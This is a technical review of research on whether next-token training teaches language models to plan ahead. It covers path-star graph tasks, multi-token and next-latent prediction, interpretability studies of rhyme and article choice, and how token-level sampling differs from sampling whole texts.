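If a model does badly after its own mistakes because it never saw them in training, developers can include those mistakes in training. Reinforcement learning already does this, because it trains the model on its own responses. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, 2026) does it more directly, by adding the beginnings of a model's failed solutions to the prompts and training the model on continuations that still reach a valid solution. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0 to 37.5 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 37.6 to 47.8 percent on Minerva, another set of mathematics problems. *ReflectPO* similarly trains agents on runs in which they reflect on an error and then return to the task.

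These methods need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, avoid this need by comparing the model's output with real text. They first measured how far the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model drifts from real text after ordinary teacher forcing on programming problems. They used a frozen copy of the original model to turn each completion into a list of numbers summarizing its features. The average features of generated and real completions differed more as the completions got longer.

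Their training method reduces this difference. For each context, the model writes several continuations of only eight tokens. A continuation earns a higher reward if its features resemble those of the real continuation and a lower one if they resemble those of the model's other continuations, which keeps the model from writing the same thing every time. The method also includes ordinary next-token training. Although the training continuations were only eight tokens long, the model's output stayed closer to real text at every length the researchers measured. The model also wrote correct programs at least as often as one trained by reinforcement learning on unit tests, and predicted unseen text better than one trained by teacher forcing alone. The gains held for models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

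Reinforcement learning from unit tests made the model's programs correct more often, but it also moved the model's output further from real text. So the drift from human writing that some studies of exposure bias measure doesn't have to mean a higher chance of failing at the task.

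## Whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead

Arguments about compounding error usually start from a model whose next-token distributions are nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether teacher forcing always produces such a model. The exact factors give the lowest possible loss, but training may not find them, because it starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. If no small step leads towards the right factors, the network can settle on a worse solution, and more data of the same kind won't help.

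### A graph with one decision

Their test is the path-star task. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length that never meet. The model reads the graph's edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. It then has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a graph with two arms of four nodes each, counting the start:

Edges: 9→1, 5→8, 2→6, 5→3, 8→2, 3→9

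Start: 5. Goal: 1.

Correct path: 5, 3, 9, 1

Only the first step requires a choice, because 5 leads to both 8 and 3. Working backwards from 1 is easier than exploring both arms. Only 9 leads to 1, and only 3 leads to 9, so the first step must be 3. That choice depends on nodes that come later in the answer, just as the article depended on the noun in the fruit example.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true 3 when it predicts the 9, and the true 9 when it predicts the 1. It can get both right by finding the edge that begins with the previous node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They argue that because the rule is so simple, a network learns it early and then learns nothing more from the later nodes.

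The model then has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. The search is a chain of lookups, and one wrong lookup leads to an unrelated node, so a network that has learned most of the chain does no better than one that has learned none of it. If each of four lookups has ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that learning this way takes time exponential in the number of lookups. Unlimited data doesn't remove the problem, because the shortcut also fits the later nodes of every new graph.

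The right solution does have a lower loss. With d arms, a network that guesses the first step and uses the shortcut for the rest has an average loss of ln d per path, or 1.61 for five arms, while a network that searches backwards has a loss of zero. But a partly correct search doesn't lower the loss.

### One path in d

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 graphs with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. The training and test graphs had the same number of arms and the same length, so the networks were never tested on an unfamiliar size. They trained a small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design, from scratch, and further trained GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. Training continued until the networks reproduced their training paths perfectly. The networks that took less compute to train went through the data up to 500 times, in case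 the skill appeared late.

On new graphs, all three kinds of network got about 1/d of the paths right (50 percent with two arms, 20 percent with five), which is no better than guessing the first step at random. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step and let the network continue. In almost every setting, it followed that arm to the end nearly 100 percent of the time, whether or not the goal was there. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same failure in a more recent left-to-right model, which stayed at 20 percent on graphs with five arms.

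The mistake comes at the first decision, so this is not compounding error. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program for checking and backtracking could recover a plan from such a model. That conclusion seems too strong for this task. Since the network follows any arm correctly, a program could force each possible first step in turn and keep the path that ends at the goal, though the program would then be doing the search.

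Bachmann and Nagarajan helped locate the cause by removing the shortcut. They replaced the true path in the network's input with copies of a placeholder, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. In most cases, it could no longer fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, though, it learned the task and also solved new graphs. When GPT-2 Large was trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes, its accuracy rose earlier for nodes near the goal than for nodes near the start, as one would expect if it was learning the search backwards. On the graphs where the network succeeded, it could learn the first step once predicting the other nodes also required lookahead.

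They also kept teacher forcing but reversed the path, so that the network wrote the goal first. Every step is then a single lookup, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. So the architecture can follow an edge backwards, and writing one token at a time doesn't prevent it from solving this task. The placeholder experiment, unlike the reversal, shows that a network can learn to do all the lookups before it writes anything, though only for the easier graphs.

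### Easier cases of the same problem

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable with fairly small changes, most of which kept teacher forcing and next-token prediction. The experiments trained eight-layer transformers on new graphs throughout, 100 million in total, and put the start and goal before the edges instead of after them. Without further changes, the networks still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the original result.

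Frydenlund then tried further changes, with five runs for each graph size, and counted a run as a success if accuracy exceeded 95 percent. The task became learnable on small graphs when the goal could be any node on an arm rather than only the last one. It also became learnable when the training graphs had arms of different lengths, when some nodes of the true path were hidden or replaced in the input, or when the networks trained only on certain branching trees and were tested on path-star graphs.

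Frydenlund argues that all these changes supply easier cases of the same problem. If the goal in the example is 3, the network has to find only the node next to the start. If the goal is 9, it needs one backward lookup, and if the goal is 1, it needs two. A network can therefore learn the search gradually. Moving the goal leaves the shortcut available, because the network still receives the true path in training. So the shortcut can't be the whole reason for the failure.

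The successes were fragile. When Frydenlund moved the goal but otherwise returned to the original set-up, with a fixed set of graphs and 100 possible labels, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Another team had tried the same change and reported failure, which could easily happen with only a few runs. None of the changes kept working as the arms grew longer or increased in number. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with larger graphs of more general shapes.

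In another experiment, the network had to list the first and last node of each arm, in pairs, before giving its answer. It learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The networks could identify the first nodes and the last nodes but failed to match them, although matching them only requires following edges, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. This distinction is partly a matter of wording, because a network that reconstructs an arm before writing its first node is looking ahead.

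These results fit the view of Blondel and colleagues that the difficulty is in reaching the minimum of the loss. Even a loss with the right minimum can lead a network away from it during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimization, but specifically to optimization "under the next-token objective", because a transformer can learn the task with a small change to that objective.

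### How predicting two tokens helps

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In multi-token prediction, a network has several output heads, small final layers that each predict a different future token from the same context. The training loss averages over all the heads. In these experiments, the network generated text using only the next-token head, so generation remained autoregressive.

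On graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy with every amount of data tested. Adding a head to predict the token after next raised accuracy to 100 percent with 500,000 training examples.

To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues analyze a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two arms of three nodes each. The path consists of the start, a middle node and the goal, and the input ends with the goal followed by the start. The network can find the middle node in two stages. The first layer attends to the token just before the start, which is the goal. The second layer then locates the goal in the list of edges and retrieves the node that leads to it.

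At the beginning of training, however, the second layer gives equal weight to every position. The middle node appears somewhere in the list of edges but never in the position just before the start, which always holds the goal. Next-token training therefore teaches the first layer to attend less to that position, even though it is the one it needs to attend to. The extra head is trained to predict the goal, and its training signal reaches the first layer without passing through the second. Once the first layer has learned to attend to the goal, the second can learn the lookup.

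Huang and colleagues prove this for the simplified network, treating the training of its two layers as separate phases. They also find similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The proof gives a clear case of next-token training steering a network away from a solution it could represent. It doesn't establish how often this happens in larger networks or on other tasks.

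They also designed a task without the shortcut, using a binary tree. Every node on the path before the goal has two branches, so knowing the previous node isn't enough to predict the next one. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited. Multi-token training therefore has a benefit beyond blocking the shortcut.

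The binary tree also gives the network the easier cases that Frydenlund considers essential, because the last decision requires looking one step ahead, the one before it two steps, and so on. Next-token training may have improved because the shortcut was gone, because the easier cases were there, or for both reasons.

Huang and colleagues also tested two kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3 percent with next-token training to 64.9 percent with seven predicted tokens. In 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem in which each rule has three parts, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 87.5 percent. Predicting more tokens didn't always help, and accuracy on 3-SAT fell from 69.5 percent with three predicted tokens to 63.1 percent with four.

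### Other ways to train for the future

Multi-token prediction doesn't always solve the path-star task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares multi-token prediction with training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens. On graphs with five arms of five nodes and 30 possible labels, only the model trained on token order reached perfect accuracy. Multi-token models with four heads failed. Frydenlund found that a similar method, which trains the model to rank nearer tokens above more distant ones, worked better than two other ways of predicting a set of future tokens.

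Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer to predict its own future internal state. A small extra network receives the transformer's current state and the next token, and predicts the transformer's state after it reads that token. Applied repeatedly, the extra network can predict states several steps ahead. To make these predictions accurate, the transformer has to include in each state the information it will need later. The extra network isn't needed to generate text after training.

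In the original path-star setting, with 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, this method solved nearly all graphs of three kinds: two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven. None of the rival methods, including multi-token prediction, did so. Teoh and colleagues point out that two of the rivals had done better in earlier studies, which used 50 labels and new graphs at every step. Teoh and colleagues also set the number of steps to predict so that the goal was within reach from the start node, whereas in ordinary text nobody knows in advance how far ahead the important word is.

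The networks' errors on Countdown show how poor lookahead affects an answer. Given 90, 8, 20 and 50 and the target 24, a correct answer is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The networks made most of their calculation errors in the last equation. They had used up the numbers in a way that couldn't reach the target, so they wrote a false equation that ended in the target anyway. One would also expect this error from a writer who can't revise earlier equations.

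Teoh and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown and on ordinary language modelling, for which they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Lower perplexity means better next-token prediction.

| Training | Countdown accuracy | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on eight language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.1% | 10.52 | 58.8% |
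| Multi-token | 57.3% | 11.00 | 58.7% |
| Next-latent | 58.7% | 10.88 | 59.2% |

The methods looked eight steps ahead on Countdown and two on web text. Both greatly improved accuracy on Countdown, though the figures aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used a different set-up. However, both methods made ordinary next-token prediction slightly worse and hardly changed the benchmark average. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, next-latent training improved perplexity from 20.3 to 17.8.

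All these methods change training but leave the amount of computation per generated token the same. *Thinking into the Future* describes latent lookahead, a method that also adds computation before some tokens. The model feeds its internal state back into its input several times to look ahead without choosing any words. Training compares each resulting state with the actual token at the corresponding position. The states can also influence one another in both directions, so a guess about a later token can change the guess about an earlier one.

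A small Sudoku shows why that could help. If the first empty cell in a row could be 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only be 3, then the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to work out the later cell before it writes the earlier one.

| Task | Next-token training | Extra computation only | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
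| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logical reasoning) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The models in the middle column got extra blank tokens in their input, which gave them more computation but no training to predict the future. Latent lookahead did better than these models on every task, so the extra computation can't explain the whole gain. But it still failed on most of the full-size Sudokus and mazes, and it slows generation because the extra states have to be computed one after another.

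### From graphs to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing causes similar trouble in fiction. Suppose a novel opens with a conflict, then gives a backstory that is later used to resolve it. The author had to think of the backstory before writing the opening. A model in training sees the novel's actual conflict and backstory when it predicts the resolution, so it may learn to deduce the resolution without learning to prepare for it. They predict that such a model would generate arbitrary conflicts and backstories and then force a resolution. They acknowledge that this is hard to test, and Frydenlund objects that they offer no experiment.

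Teoh and colleagues ran a related test on 2.7 million short children's stories. After training, they froze each network and trained simple classifiers to predict future words, up to 20 tokens ahead, from its internal states. States from next-latent training contained more information about distant words than states from next-token training, with no loss of accuracy on the next word. So next-token training had left out some information about future words that the network could have held. This result doesn't show whether the missing information made the stories worse.

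A large model's training also differs from the path-star experiments in ways that should make lookahead easier to learn. In the experiments, the labels are meaningless and the goal is always the same distance away. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, including short ones that could be steps towards longer ones, and Frydenlund's networks could learn the search when they had such variety. However, Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search. Variety may also not be enough, since the same networks still failed on larger graphs, and GPT-2 Large failed despite having been trained on ordinary text.

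The small gains on language benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Varied text may already teach the lookahead that these benchmarks need, or the benchmarks may need very little. Developers have still adopted multi-token prediction in large models, including DeepSeek-V3, according to Huang and colleagues. Multi-token prediction also allows faster generation, so its popularity doesn't prove that it improves planning.

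Reinforcement learning removes the true path from the input, because the model trains on its own answers. This alone may not solve the path-star task. A network that already follows every arm correctly earns the reward whenever it guesses the right first step. The reward indicates only whether that guess was right, whereas teacher forcing also supplies the correct step. The backward search would therefore be as hard to learn as before.

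Reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its reasoning before answering. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which uses star graphs to study planning inside the network, avoids reinforcement learning for this reason. A model that writes "1, 9, 3, 5" in its chain of thought has turned the task into a series of single lookups, and then only has to copy the path in reverse. Small networks can learn those lookups if they are given the reversed path, but they may not discover the order themselves. When Frydenlund trained networks to list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering, they didn't find the simple solution of starting from the goal. A model trained on varied text has an advantage because it has seen many examples of people working backwards.

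## Whether trained models prepare later words before writing them

Researchers can also look inside a trained model for signs of words it hasn't written yet. A later word may be decodable, meaning a separate program can predict it from the model's internal activations. The model may also use that information, in which case changing it would change the text. Neither finding would settle whether the model compares several continuations before it starts on one.

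### What passes from one token to the next

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its context. Every layer updates these states, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) sets out which results are available at each layer and position. Layer 21, for example, computes a token's state from the states that layer 20 produced for that token and all the tokens before it. If layer 20's state at the word "a" indicates that a pear is likely, the layers above it can use this information at every later position.

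The last layer's output becomes the next-token distribution, since there is no layer above to use it, and only the token sampled from that distribution enters the next forward pass, at the bottom layer. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4, and "a" is sampled, the next pass doesn't receive those probabilities unless lower layers had also computed them. Attention can carry lower layers' results to later tokens, but the information moves up a layer each time, so the fixed number of layers limits how many times it can be passed on.

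### What training rewards

Teacher forcing adds up the losses on all the tokens of a text. Later positions use earlier hidden states, so changing an early state can lower the loss on a later token, and training adjusts early computation accordingly. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term "pre-caching" for computing something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. The paper's rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that what the model computes for the next token happens to be useful later as well. For example, in a story about a dog, a representation of the dog helps predict both the next word and a word ten places later.

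Rofin and colleagues describe another source of apparently useless computation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns a computation that helps immediately at some positions, it may perform that computation at others too.

However, teacher forcing does not reward a model for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict. In the fruit example, the noun is certain after "an", but after "a" it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model could make its own output more predictable by always writing "an". This would not reduce its training loss, because the context comes from real texts, and 60 percent of those begin with "a" regardless of what the model would write. Raising the probability of "an" above 0.4 increases the loss on the article and leaves the loss on the noun unchanged.

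To assign the right probabilities to "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the noun that follows, so even plain next-token training rewards looking one word ahead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with the phrase "An astronomer".

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this reward is often too weak, because under teacher forcing a model never has to continue from the wrong article. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan.

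### Training without the reward for preparation

Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by removing the training signal that produces it, a method they call myopic training. The network can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce the loss on later tokens. If an ordinary network does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must be important for the task.

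The first experiment used a task that requires preparing for later outputs. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a signal. Usually it only has to repeat x, but when the signal is on, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing a sine doesn't help with the output at the position where the number arrives, but computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. On a measure of error where always answering zero scores 1.26, ordinary networks scored between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary networks computed each sine in advance, even when the signal was on at only one position in a hundred and about 90 percent of the sines were never needed.

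The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. With the earlier states blanked out, the loss was 5.33. Reading earlier states lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training, and the myopic model kept 94 percent of that benefit. The myopic model, which could devote all its computation to the next token, did better on the first few tokens of a text and worse after that. Wu and colleagues concluded that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs, meaning that what they compute to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

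The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of unlearning pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in tiny models trained from scratch on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model, so simple syntax didn't depend on pre-caching, but a token's position within the whole story did seem to.

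They also examined Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They removed individual features, which are patterns in the hidden state that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. The features that affected one much more than the other tended to involve code or other formal text. They then trained linear formulas that use the hidden state to predict tokens up to five places further on. These formulas relied less on the features that mainly affected later tokens than on those that mainly affected the next one.

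Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about average text, but a mechanism that operates only in rare situations, such as the end of a line of verse, would hardly affect the average.

### Reading later text from hidden states

Much of the older evidence comes from probes, small programs that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single token's hidden state in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could predict what the model would write beyond the next token. At some layers, the accuracy exceeded 48 percent.

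A survey by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describes this result as "proving that transformers implicitly build multi-step plans". The result doesn't prove this. A hidden state at "Statue of", for example, may predict several later words simply because they usually follow. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen require more than a later word that can be read from a hidden state before they call something planning.

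Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict broader properties of whole responses. The probes used the hidden states that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had formed after reading a prompt, before writing anything. They did better than chance at predicting the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story and the multiple-choice answer at the end of an explanation. They also worked on prompts from datasets they had not been trained on. Within each family of models, the probes predicted better for larger models.

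These predictions reach further ahead than any others described here, but the prompt explains some of them. A request for ten tips implies a longer answer than a request for one, and a hard problem implies more steps. A probe can use such clues to predict features of the response even if the model has no plan. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test at later points in the response, for the story animal and for whether an answer would be correct, accuracy fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret the dip as a shift from global planning to local writing, but it could also mean that the model never maintained the information as a plan.

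In ordinary text, probes for exact words work over much shorter distances. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters on a broad collection of texts. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes were linear and trained on 1,000 texts, so they could have missed information in a more complicated form.

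There is also behavioural evidence that an answer can shape a long stretch of text before the answer appears. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a chain of thought that rationalized it. But whatever biased the model stays in the context throughout, so it could influence each step directly, without the model first settling on an answer.

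### One word ahead

The clearest evidence that models use information about a later word comes from choices between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time when it was correct, and the two smallest never wrote it. In a similar task, models that could do the arithmetic still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

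Inside the models, they found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero where a model had correctly chosen "an" lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five where a model had failed to choose "an" raised it, and this also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and needs no special preparation.

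The "accountant" feature may simply be tied to the word "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. The noun features therefore work partly through separate features for choosing an article. This meets their criterion for planning, since a representation of the later word influences the word before it, though over the shortest possible distance.

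Maar and colleagues tested the same behaviour in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a hidden state while the model runs. To steer a model from "eye" towards "heart", they averaged the hidden states from questions about each, then added the difference between the two averages at the end of a question. In every model, this changed the later noun and also shifted the article before it from "an" towards "a". They conclude that this kind of planning begins at 1 billion parameters. This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen less than it appears to, because strong steering can shift the article even in a model that rarely gets "an" right unaided.

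### A rhyme prepared before the line

Rhyming verse allows a test over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how, they built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features had led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

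They then changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" also changed the last word, but only when they made the change at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme, but the earlier words in the line fit the added word.

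These experiments show that the model can use a representation of a specific word to shape a whole line, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their stand-in model missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

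### The same question in open models

Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes in all 23 models they tested. For example, they steered a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters away from rhymes with "wing" and towards rhymes with "light". Its line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most of the models, however, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its hidden state is much like changing the prompt. Steering there would have the same effect on a model that selected a rhyme only at the end of the second line, based on the last word of the first. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

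Ma and Rui examined this difference in 14 models from three families. They ran a model on two prompts with different rhymes, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear", and copied a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the copied state controlled the rhyme, the model would end its line with a word like "appear" even though its prompt ended with "fright". The table gives the share of lines that rhymed with the second prompt when Ma and Rui copied the hidden states of all layers at one position.

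| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. In that model, five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried most of the information about the rhyme. Probes could also read the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, about eight tokens before it appeared, but those models made almost no use of that information. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, though the contrast in the table is too large for the small sample to matter much.

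The near-zero figures don't prove that the other models write without planning ahead. The rhyme word stays in the context, so a model can retrieve it at any point in the second line, including the beginning. The 67 percent doesn't prove that Gemma builds its line around the rhyme either, because Ma and Rui scored only the last word. Settling that requires examining the earlier words in the line.

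Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would choose a word that rhymes with "brick", which ended the deleted line. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, they recovered the new rhyme at about the same rate, which suggests that the models had adapted the earlier words to it.

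Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result from a different test. They could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. They then cut the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model finish both. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered lines, those lines should have been easier to finish with it, but they weren't. But the steering was still active when the model wrote the last word, so it may have hidden a small effect of the earlier wording.

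Both teams found that much of the computation behind the rhyme happens near the end of the line. In the Qwen models, features that represent the approaching end of a line typically direct attention back to the first line, which supplies the rhyme. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular word such as "night" became active slightly earlier and helped produce a phrase like "in the night". In the Gemma 2 model, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually affected the output only near the end of the line. The regeneration test could detect preparation that affects only the two or three words leading up to the rhyme, so its positive result doesn't imply that these models plan the whole line.

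Larger models generally did better on these tests, but size alone isn't enough, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama shows. Maar and colleagues also found stronger effects in models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because each kind of preparation needs its own mechanism, and that models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and the open models are small by current standards, so the strongest models of late 2026 may prepare words further ahead than these results indicate.

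### Whether models compare alternatives

The couplet about the carrot is the best evidence that a model can have more than one ending available. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and the model ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model works out the line each word would produce and chooses the better one.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unused alternatives in small models they had trained. They compressed the hidden states into short codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. In an artificial grammar, the information that states from before the first output token shared with the states that determined later tokens fell steadily with distance, to about a fifth of its initial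 value ten tokens ahead. In a path-finding task, the shared information didn't fade in this way. On short paths, the early states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as expected if the model were working backwards from the goal.

Each graph in that task had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no shared nodes between the start and the goal. When models trained on next-token prediction wrote one correct path, their early states also contained information about the other. These states held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long paths. The models were right 92 percent of the time on short paths and 60 percent on long ones.

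So the early states distinguish a good path that the model didn't take from a bad one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only this statistical relationship and did not change the states to see whether the model would choose a different path. A network that marked every node with a route to the goal would also hold information about both correct paths, without comparing them.

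## Choosing good tokens versus choosing a good whole text

Developers also choose how to sample tokens from a trained model, and that choice can make a text better or worse regardless of what happens inside the network. Sampling from the model's next-token distributions without altering them produces each text with exactly the probability the model gives it. Many systems alter these distributions to avoid unlikely tokens or force a required format, but applying a rule to each token's distribution is not the same as applying it to whole texts.

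### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. In the fruit example, it starts with "a", which has probability 0.6 only because two texts, "a pear" and "a plum", begin with it. "Pear" and "plum" then tie, so greedy decoding writes one of those two texts, each with probability 0.3, and never writes "an apple", the most probable text at 0.4.

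A milder rule lowers the temperature. It raises every next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours likely tokens without always choosing the top one. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole texts gives what researchers call the power distribution. With α = 2, the two calculations are:

| Text | Original | Squaring whole texts | Squaring token by token |
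|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 0.4 | 0.16 / 0.34 = 0.47 | (0.16 / 0.52) × 1 = 0.31 |
| a pear | 0.3 | 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.26 | (0.36 / 0.52) × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| a plum | 0.3 | 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.26 | (0.36 / 0.52) × 0.5 = 0.35 |

The 0.34 is the sum of the three squared text probabilities, and the 0.52 is the sum of the two squared article probabilities. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts makes the most likely text more common, while squaring token by token makes it less common. With α = 4 the gap widens, and the most likely text has probability 0.61 under the first method and 0.16 under the second.

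Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent. For the word "a", the whole-text version squares each text's probability before adding, which gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while the token version adds first and then squares, which gives (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36. Low temperature thus favours a token with many mediocre continuations over a token with one good one. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling. The whole-text version divides every text's squared probability by the same 0.34. The token version divides "an apple" by 0.52 but "a pear" by 0.52 × 0.5, and the smaller divisor favours texts with an uncertain step.

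One can still sample from the power distribution one token at a time by multiplying each squared next-token probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all completions that could follow that token. This gives 0.36 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.18 for "a" and 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 for "an", which are the right proportions. The extra factor plays the same role as the soft value, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that computing it requires a sum over all possible completions.

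### Required endings

Many applications need text in a fixed format, such as a valid database query. The usual method is masking, which blocks any token that would make a valid text impossible and rescales the probabilities of the others. Every finished text is then valid, but the relative frequencies of the valid texts no longer match the model's original probabilities.

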